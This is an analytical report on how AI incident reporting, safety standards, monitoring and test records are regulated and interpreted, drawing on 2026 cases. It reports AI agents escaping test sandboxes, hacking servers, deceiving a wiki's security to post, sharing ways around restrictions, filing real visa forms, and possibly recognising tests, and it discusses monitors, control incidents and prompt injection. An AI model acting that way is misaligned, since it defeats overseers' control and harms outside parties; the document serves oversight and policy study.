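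Bastians and Herbosch's argument is therefore stronger for future incidents than for this one. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI did not formally report. Independent researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. Even if the researchers are right, the attack failed and caused no harm, so it was at most a near miss.

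In a more serious case, Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Whether Google had to report the incident would again depend on whether the model was on the market and how much harm it did.

### The German wiki

The wiki edits are harder to fit into the Act. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, compares them with each harm in the Act's definition of a serious incident and concludes that they don't meet it. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and thousands of posts on a dormant wiki fall well short of serious harm to property.

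Hennis's conclusion is probably correct. The best argument for a duty to report is that the edits were a cybersecurity breach. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the agents had permission only to read the site, and that they got around restrictions and deceived its security systems to post. But the site was a wiki that anyone could edit, and the Code requires reports only of serious breaches.

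News reports disagree about whether OpenAI told the Commission anyway. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* reported on 7 September that it had, as did Fortune, which added that the Commission would not say when the report had arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) quotes the spokesman as saying "We have indeed received an incident report". The quote does not specify which incident, so he may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

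The Code mainly leaves near misses for the company to handle internally. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), Hennis points out that a near miss can require a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. The wiki could qualify as a near miss, since the agents used it to share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI would then have had to consider what the edits revealed about its safeguards, even if it didn't have to report the incident to the AI Office.

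The Code also suggests monitoring public forums for signs of how a model is being used. That might have found the wiki posts sooner.

### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model and require a company to reduce risks. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also fine companies, including for supplying incomplete information, up to the same limits as the AI Office's fines for high-risk systems. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to 3% of that turnover, or €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

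The breach and the likely deadline for reporting it both came before August. A company could dispute a fine for a report due before then, but its case would be weaker if it still had not filed the report afterwards.

The Commission began in October by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission has also asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since.

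*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. The Commission says it is still assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That approach would avoid the argument over what makes an incident serious, because Article 55 separately requires companies to assess risks from a model's development. The research exemption would still be an obstacle, and legal experts doubt that the Act covers incidents during tests.

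The AI Office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to check them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the EU does not require that an incident be independently investigated or that its lessons be routinely shared with other developers. OpenAI's report to the EU therefore did not oblige the company to let METR investigate.

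The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but retesting GPT-5.6 Sol would not show why OpenAI resumed its cyber tests so soon after the server takeover.

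## Voluntary standards and US federal guidance

The EU AI Act and the state laws on frontier AI mostly leave companies to choose their own tests, so many companies look to voluntary standards. The two best known are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Neither calls for fault injection. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published more specific voluntary guidance for companies whose AI agents might get out of control during a test. It recommends testing safeguards and rehearsing for incidents.

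### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation finds and controls its risks. An annex lists 38 controls. The organisation decides which ones it needs and has to justify leaving any out. Several of them concern testing and incidents:

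| Subject | What the organisation does | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Documents how it will check the system, and against which criteria | The supplier sets a target for correct orders |
| Monitoring | Plans how it will monitor, repair and update the system | The supplier counts wrong orders after each update |
| Event logs | Decides when the system keeps logs, which must include when it is in use | The system stores every stock count the agent receives |
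| Incident communication | Plans how it will tell users about incidents | The supplier warns hospitals that stock counts were out of date |
| Outside reports | Gives people a way to report harm | A pharmacist can report a missed order |

There is no separate control for safe failure, but the accompanying guidance suggests a plan for managing failures, for example by going back to an earlier version or turning off a feature. The incident control sets no deadline.

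An organisation can hire an outside firm to certify its management system. The auditors first review the documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

Suppose the pharmacy agent's supplier promises to replay 500 past orders before each release and to get at least 98% right. The auditor asks for the latest test report, which shows a score of 98.4%, a signature and a note on how staff dealt with the eight errors. The supplier has done what it promised. But all 500 orders used correct stock counts, and the auditor has no duty to freeze the stock tool and see what the agent does next.

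The result would be different if the supplier's own procedures called for a monthly test with a day-old count. The auditor could then ask for 12 reports, and finding only three would be a problem. But the supplier could still keep its certificate after the agent failed one of those tests, as long as staff handled the failure as their procedures require. The certificate covers how the organisation manages its tests and doesn't show that the system passed one with an injected fault.

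Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, more than a year before its agents filed real visa applications during tests. The auditors' job didn't include blocking a practice website and watching the agents, so the filings don't mean the auditors did a bad job. The certificate also doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised European standard would.

### The NIST framework

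NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework lists outcomes that an organisation should aim for, in four groups called govern, map, measure and manage. NIST doesn't certify anyone against it.

Some of these outcomes come closer to failure injection than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. The organisation should demonstrate that a system can fail safely, especially when used beyond the limits of its knowledge. It should also evaluate resilience, have a way to switch the system off, and plan for failures in high-risk data or AI systems from other companies. For the pharmacy, that could include the stock tool. When something goes wrong, the organisation should tell the people concerned, including affected communities.

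A company that took the NIST framework seriously would probably inject faults, because it is hard to demonstrate safe failure without making something fail. But the framework doesn't specify any faults, pass marks or reporting deadlines, and a company can choose which outcomes to pursue. One hospital might cut off the stock tool every month to see how its staff cope, another might only write a one-page contingency plan, and both could say they use the framework.

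### What ISO/IEC 24029 adds

ISO/IEC 24029, which covers the robustness of neural networks, is narrower and more mathematical. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, describes statistical, empirical and formal ways to assess robustness. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a range instead of testing a sample.

Suppose the pharmacy puts a camera above a shelf, and a small neural network labels each picture "stocked" or "low". Call the picture *x* and the network's label *f*(*x*). The network is stable around that picture, within a margin *ε*, if

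*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every picture *x′* in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than *ε*.

If *ε* is 2% of the brightness scale, a proof shows that no combination of pixel changes up to 2% will change the label. Testing gives weaker assurance. If engineers try 10,000 random alterations and the label never changes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such alterations would change it. A rare alteration that changes the label could still exist, and an attacker could search for it.

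The proof doesn't show that the label is right. If the camera freezes on yesterday's picture of a full shelf, even a stable network will label the shelf "stocked" when it is empty. ISO/IEC 24029 makes robustness testing more rigorous, but it doesn't replace failure injection. Formal proofs also require much more computation as networks grow, so they are of little use for the large language models behind most AI agents.

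### Ten key practices for agents under test

In mid-October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

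OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all said that their models got out of test environments over the summer and hacked real organisations or websites. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing such environments. Its ten practices follow an incident from preparation to disclosure:

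| Stage | Key practices | An event from 2026 that they address |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Trained and organised staff | OpenAI's agents got around their sandbox |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Checking and securing the monitors | Anthropic took 72 days to find a false police tip in its logs |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Containing and shutting down the activity | OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a run could continue after an alert |
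| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Informing the public | OpenAI knew about the German wiki for weeks without disclosing it |

### What counts as a control incident

The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers measures that set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight, including implicit ones. The event can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company.

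A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. The definitions would apply to some typical cases as follows:

| Event | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its sandbox, and staff stop it before it contacts anyone | Control incident | Outsiders need not be affected |
| An agent files a real visa form because the practice site won't load | Probably a control incident | The operator meant the agent to use only practice sites |
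| The pharmacy agent splits a large order in two to avoid needing a manager's approval | Control incident, if significant | The agent got around human oversight |
| A sandbox has an open internet connection for a week, but no agent uses it | Near miss | An agent could foreseeably have used it |
| The pharmacy agent orders too little because the stock count is old | Neither | The agent stayed within its task and its limits |

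This definition is much broader than California's in some ways. It would have covered the server takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July and probably the agents' message board in May, both of which came before the Hugging Face breach.

It also lacks the exception that California's deception category makes for tests that tempt an agent to misbehave. An escape that the operator instructed doesn't count, but an escape could count if the operator only left a way out to see what would happen. A company that runs hundreds of such tests on an isolated network might record hundreds of control incidents, most of them harmless. The agencies recommend that each organisation score incidents by severity, but they leave a common scale for future work.

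However, the definition leaves out most of the silent failures that failure injection reveals, such as the last case in the table. NIST's other work may cover them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, which covered harm from malfunctions and misuse as well as attacks on AI systems. NIST now plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

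In a press release four days after Johnson's article, NSA (2026) summarized control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". A company that read only the press release might wrongly ignore an agent that escaped but did no damage outside.

### Why attacks by outsiders don't count

An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker might hide a sentence on a web page telling any agent that reads it to send out private files. If an agent obeys, the agencies treat its action as instructed, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. They treat the effects of a backdoor deliberately planted in a model the same way.

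The distinction makes sense because after an attack the company has to shut out an intruder, whereas after a control incident there may be no intruder, and the company has to find out why its own agent crossed a limit. The agencies add that the AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The Hugging Face breach was both, since OpenAI's agents were the source and Hugging Face's servers were the target.

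It may take days to establish whether an agent was following an attacker's instruction, and a company that wanted to avoid the label could blame text the agent had read. Messages between agents can also make this unclear. OpenAI's agents shared advice on their message board, so each could in theory have been following another's suggestion. The definition should still cover them, because it refers to "one or more" agents acting without instructions. Otherwise, a group of agents could fall outside the definition just because they had sent one another suggestions.

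An ordinary injected fault doesn't raise this problem. A website that fails to load contains no instruction, so the agent's response is its own choice.

### Testing safeguards before relying on them

The agencies recommend testing and red-teaming control measures before deploying them, using both people and AI systems. This is the guidance closest to failure injection, although it doesn't list faults to inject. An operator could follow it by attacking a safeguard that is working normally. A more revealing test would be to switch off one safeguard on an isolated network and check whether the next one stops a test agent.

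Such tests can themselves cause incidents, so the agencies would use AI systems for red-teaming only where actions outside the task could not harm critical systems. They also tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. An operator following that advice can't assume that a network is isolated just because it was configured to be, as Anthropic found when a configuration error connected its agents to the internet.

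Monitors also need testing. A broken monitor raises no alarm, but neither does a working one with nothing to report, so a fault may go unnoticed for weeks. Testers can check a monitor by inserting a record of known bad behaviour and seeing whether it raises an alarm. These checks matter more as companies replace human monitors with AI. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies now rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

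The agencies also recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. Suppose a company wants to be able to stop all its agents within 15 minutes. In a drill on a Saturday night, the alarm and the shutdown command both work, but stopping the agents takes 50 minutes because the engineer on call needs approval from a manager who is asleep. Testing the software alone would not have found that delay. If the drill includes reporting, the company may also discover that nobody knows which government office to call.

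### Evidence, restarts and notification

The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning computing environments that operators discard after one task. This makes it harder for agents to leave something behind for later, but it can also destroy evidence of what they did. Operators therefore need to routinely copy the logs somewhere safe before discarding the environment, since they may learn of an incident only months later.

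Before restarting, the operator should verify and strengthen its containment. A list of completed repairs is weak evidence that agents can't get out again. Recreating the original incident's conditions on an isolated network and checking that the repaired safeguards hold would be more convincing. The operator should also test routes the agents didn't use last time, since they may find another way out.

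According to Johnson, the guidance also calls for shutdown policies and for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart, once they know the risks. At OpenAI, asking an executive to approve the July restart would have helped only if someone had told that executive about the message board.

Companies should also give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. This would have helped the moderator of the German wiki in June. Notifying affected parties is separate from notifying government, although in the case of the visa forms the US government was also an affected party.

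The agencies also recommend independent outside auditors. Johnson notes that critics want AI companies to use established cybersecurity firms and depend less on small research groups such as METR. Cybersecurity firms know more about investigating break-ins, but METR specializes in how models behave, and investigating a control incident requires expertise in both. OpenAI used both kinds of investigator after the Hugging Face breach.

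### The White House demand and the Accord

A week before the agencies published this voluntary guidance, the White House had said reporting was compulsory. President Trump had just created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new Super Intelligence*, 2026). On 9 October the task force issued the reporting demand, first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

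*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the Trump administration's directive as an instruction to report any "rogue behavior" and correct it immediately. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force called this a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

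The administration's two texts would work better as one. The task force's demand sounds compulsory but doesn't define "rogue behavior", while the agencies' guidance has a usable definition but imposes no duty. A cautious company could combine them by reporting every significant control incident immediately. A less cautious one could decide that an agent's escape doesn't count as rogue behavior if it did no harm.

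The task force may clarify this. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

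On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor |
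| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls are due |

The auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably use. Until then, an auditor could check a company against its own promises or the ten key practices. The new standards could require companies to test their safeguards with injected faults or, like ISO/IEC 42001, require only a documented procedure.

The Accord would bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois's law requires them. Stan reports that Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", but a company can break it without a fine, whereas an Illinois developer that skips its required audit will be breaking the law.

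### What is binding, and how voluntary texts gain force

None of these texts yet gives a US authority a clear way to fine an AI developer for failing to report a control incident:

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Direct consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Possible loss of the certificate |
| ISO/IEC 24029 and the NIST framework | Voluntary | None |
| Ten key practices | Voluntary, though the agencies "strongly encourage" their use | None |
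| Task force demand | Compulsory, according to the White House | No stated penalty |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments | Political pressure |

The White House can punish a private company for withholding information only if a law authorizes it. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industry and national defence, to order developers of the largest models to report their red-team results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His administration could try to use the Act too, but the October demand did not set out a comparable legal mechanism.

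Voluntary texts more often become binding through contracts. A hospital could require its supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If it also wanted evidence about faults, it could require the supplier to test the agent every month with an old stock count. The federal government can set similar terms as a customer. The NSA describes the ten practices as particularly important for defenders of national security systems and the defence industry, so they could plausibly appear in defence contracts. A contractor that lied about following them to get paid could then face a fraud claim.

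State laws can also give voluntary guidance legal weight. Texas's 2025 AI law gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming. The defence also covers violations found through an internal review if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI, a companion to the framework. The law thus rewards companies for looking for problems but doesn't require them to inject faults.

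Under California's SB 53, the state's emergency office may designate a federal guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least roughly equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, but it violates state law if it makes that choice and then doesn't follow the document. The ten key practices could in principle become enforceable in this way. A large developer could also make them binding by promising to follow them in its published safety framework, since SB 53 requires it to keep such promises.

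A company may face legal consequences for ignoring the guidance even if it has signed nothing. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its safety practices. In a negligence case, a court may treat published guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. After October 2026, a developer will find it harder to argue that an agent exploiting a badly configured sandbox was unforeseeable. The guidance is weaker evidence about the July breach, which happened before the guidance existed.

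A binding federal rule on reporting cyber incidents is pending, but it doesn't fit control incidents well. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require many operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours once CISA issues the final rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, although CISA had already added more detail about attackers' techniques to its reporting form.

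CIRCIA requires the organisation that suffers an incident to report it. If the rule had applied in July and Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure, Hugging Face might have had to report the break-in. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, probably would not have had to report it.

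## What a test record can prove

A regulator who receives a test record, whether under a statute, a contract or voluntary guidance, has to decide what it proves. A record with no failures puts an upper limit on how often the system fails under the tested conditions. That limit can be low enough to be useful for ordinary failures, but no practical amount of testing can rule out very rare disasters. Test records for AI systems are harder to interpret because developers keep changing the systems and some models may detect that they are being tested.

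### The rule of three

Suppose the pharmacy agent's supplier freezes the stock count in 300 test runs, and the agent notices every time. The agent might still miss a frozen count now and then, with some unknown probability *p*. If the runs are independent and resemble real use, the chance that all *n* of them succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* would have to be for a clean record to have a chance of only 5%:

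(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three: with no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Missed counts at that limit, if the real feed freezes 1,000 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 a year |
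| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every ten years |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, traces the rule to *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*, a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a particular complication can't rule out that its rate is nearly 10%.

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so 474 runs with one failure support the same 1% limit as 300 runs with none.

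The upper limit is also not the most likely failure rate. Someone who began with no view about the agent would estimate, after 300 clean runs, that it misses about 0.33% of frozen counts. If the hospital's pharmacists miss 0.5%, a manager who compared that with the agent's 1% limit might reject the better option. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious limits can lead to bad decisions in this way. They recommend combining the results with everything already known. For AI agents, that would often raise the estimated failure rate, since the agents in AgentCheck failed about half of the bad-data scenarios.

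A regulator deciding whether a supplier has proved its claim still has good reason to use the upper limit, but should not treat it as a forecast.

### Why testing can't rule out rare disasters

Aviation engineers commonly aim for no more than one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, concludes that statistical testing cannot establish such reliability, even for software designed to tolerate faults.

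Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. Their best-known result is that a long period without failure gives only about an even chance of an equally long one to follow. The calculation is simple for separate trials. If someone starts with no view about the failure rate and sees *n* clean runs, the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is

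(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 30,000 runs without a failure, the pharmacy agent has just over a 50% chance of completing another 30,000 without one. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice and a falling number of bugs, would support stronger claims, but not strong enough ones.

In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The US had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock, 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common, at about 77 per 100 million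 miles, so the same fleet would need only two months without an injury to show that it does no worse on that measure.

These results are a reason to limit the claims made from testing, not to abandon it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that testing can justify "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should measure reliability where they can, because a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing while acknowledging how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability.

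A modest claim might be enough for the pharmacy agent, because a hospital that checks its shelves daily could tolerate an agent that misses one frozen count in 100. A machine that sets radiation doses would need a lower miss rate.

### Where AI breaks the assumptions

The rule of three applies only to faults like those in the test. Suppose the supplier's list covers 95% of the faults the agent will meet, and the agent passes 30,000 runs that sample the list in realistic proportions. In the worst case, the agent mishandles every fault in the missing 5%, so the upper limit on its overall failure rate is about 5.01%, not 0.01%. Another million runs with the same list would not bring the limit below 5%. Nobody knows how much the list really covers, because the supplier builds it from known failures, and silent failures often stay unknown.

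Strictly speaking, any change to the model, a tool or the instructions resets the count of clean runs to zero. Old results may still be relevant, but the supplier has to explain why the change could not have affected them. That is difficult with language models. Sachin Gupta, for example, found that advice meant to help an agent recover made it perform worse. A supplier that updates every month could probably manage 300 runs each time, but not 30,000. A model's provider may also change it without changing its name, and running a few fixed tests every day is an easy way to notice.

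Repeated runs can make a test look larger than it is. If the supplier runs ten scenarios 30 times each, it has 300 runs. But if the agent always passes or always fails a given scenario, those runs amount to only ten trials, and a clean record is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Backups have the same weakness. Suppose a second agent checks the first, and each misses one frozen count in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same count only once in 10,000. If they run on the same model, they may miss the same counts, in which case the second adds almost nothing. Butler and Finelli found that experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, at least at the reliability levels they studied. There is much less reason to expect independent failures from two agents built on one model than from two programs written by different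 teams.

The newest problem is that models can recognise a test. A fictional hospital with exactly 100 boxes of every medicine doesn't look real, and an agent that has seen many such exercises in training may check the stock count more carefully there than it would on a real ward. The test would then be misleading even if the agent didn't intend to deceive anyone.

In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR also noted minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It was more confident that the risk was very low because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Laboratory tests could not have provided this evidence,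 which was available only after release.

Experts can examine the same results and disagree about whether a model recognised the test. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both examined the July test in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found newer models behaved better, but disagreed about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. A pass rate alone can't show which explanation is right, because either would produce the same number.

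Comparing tests with ordinary use can help show whether the tests are representative. If the pharmacy agent rechecks the stock count in 90% of test runs but only 40% of real orders, the tests don't represent how it behaves on the ward, whatever the reason. A tester can also make it harder for the agent to recognize a test by replaying real orders and changing one reply, as AgentCheck does with stored tool replies.

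### What METR could and couldn't check at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of July. It breaks the argument about misalignment into numbered claims, for example that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

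Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR. They call the review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. That determined what they could check:

| Question | Could METR check it? |
|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the claims? | Yes, by reading the argument |
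| Does the public version leave out important evidence? | Yes, by comparing it with the internal one |
| Do Anthropic's examples fairly represent its logs? | No, because METR didn't search the logs |
| Would the tests give the same results again? | No, because METR didn't rerun them |

METR's best guess agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

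Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* that in October the company gave six METR researchers employee-level access and no longer had a veto over what they publish.

A reviewer with more access to evidence can reach a different conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that AI will automate AI research. It found that a missing answer in a staff survey had been treated as a negative one, and it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning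 threshold.

The public could check less of that deeper investigation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence, so readers know where evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

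A safeguard can stop working without its owner noticing, so an outside reader may miss the failure too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. A regular test with a known dangerous request might have exposed it within days, if the test used the route the classifier did not cover.

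### Combining evidence in a safety case

Since no single test proves much, engineers often combine their evidence in a safety case. They state a claim, divide it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each. The pharmacy agent's supplier might claim that frozen stock counts cause fewer than one missed order in 10,000. It could support that with two smaller claims:

1. The feed is frozen for at most one order in 200, according to the hospital's logs.
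2. The agent misses at most one frozen count in 100, according to 300 clean test runs.

Multiplying the two rates gives one missed order in 20,000, which is better than the supplier promised. To show that rate directly, the supplier would have needed about 60,000 orders with none missed. The safety case needs far less testing, but it depends on both claims being true. Without further assumptions, a supplier that is 95% confident in each claim can be only about 90% confident in both. The logs might also miss some freezes, which would make the first claim wrong.

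Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study how much such doubts matter. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability *x* that the argument is wrong, and that if it is right, the failure rate is at most *y*. In the worst case, a wrong argument means that the system always fails. The reviewer's overall probability of failure is then at most

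*x* + *y* − *xy*

With *x* at 10% and *y* at one in 20,000, the result is just over 10%. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because nobody expects the pharmacy agent to fail every time. But the formula shows why a regulator who seriously doubts the reasoning behind a tiny failure rate should not be reassured by it. Reducing *y* further would barely lower the result while *x* stays at 10%.

The main objection to safety cases is that the company writes them to persuade. It chooses the claims and can leave out whatever doesn't fit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, goes further and calls AI companies' claims about losing control of their models too vague to verify or disprove. She wants investigators to produce more evidence first, by forming their own hypotheses and testing them as scientists do.

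Her argument is convincing for loss of control, where nobody has a settled way to measure the risk, but it applies less to ordinary faults. The claim about frozen stock counts, for example, includes a number and a specific fault, so an inspector could disprove it in an afternoon if it were false. A regulator can also ask a reviewer to write the best case against the system, which makes it harder for a company to succeed by leaving things out.

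### What a regulator could ask for

The costs below are rough comparisons for a supplier the size of the pharmacy agent's.

| Demand | Cost | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault list with reasons | Low | Which faults the supplier considered, and why it left others out | Whether the system copes with any of them |
| Raw logs | Low to keep, high to read | What the system did, and whether each fault reached it | Errors that no component recorded |
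| Failed runs | Very low | That the supplier did not select its successes | Faults it never tried |
| Recovery times | Low | How long users were without the service | Whether the recovered system gave correct answers |
| Retest after changes | Moderate, and repeated | That the results apply to the current version | The same gaps as the first test |
| Witnessed test | Moderate | That the test happened as described, with faults the witness chose | How often rare failures occur |
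| Independent rerun | High | That the results don't depend on the supplier's staff or set-up | Faults that both teams overlooked |

A test record is most useful when it includes failed runs. Suppose the agent misses 1% of frozen counts. A batch of 300 runs has about a 5% chance of being clean, so a supplier that kept repeating the batch would get a clean one after about 20 attempts on average. If it filed only that batch, the record would be accurate but worthless. The regulator therefore needs to know how many batches the supplier ran and the results of each. It should also avoid punishing a supplier for honestly reporting a few failures, because they barely change the statistical limit.

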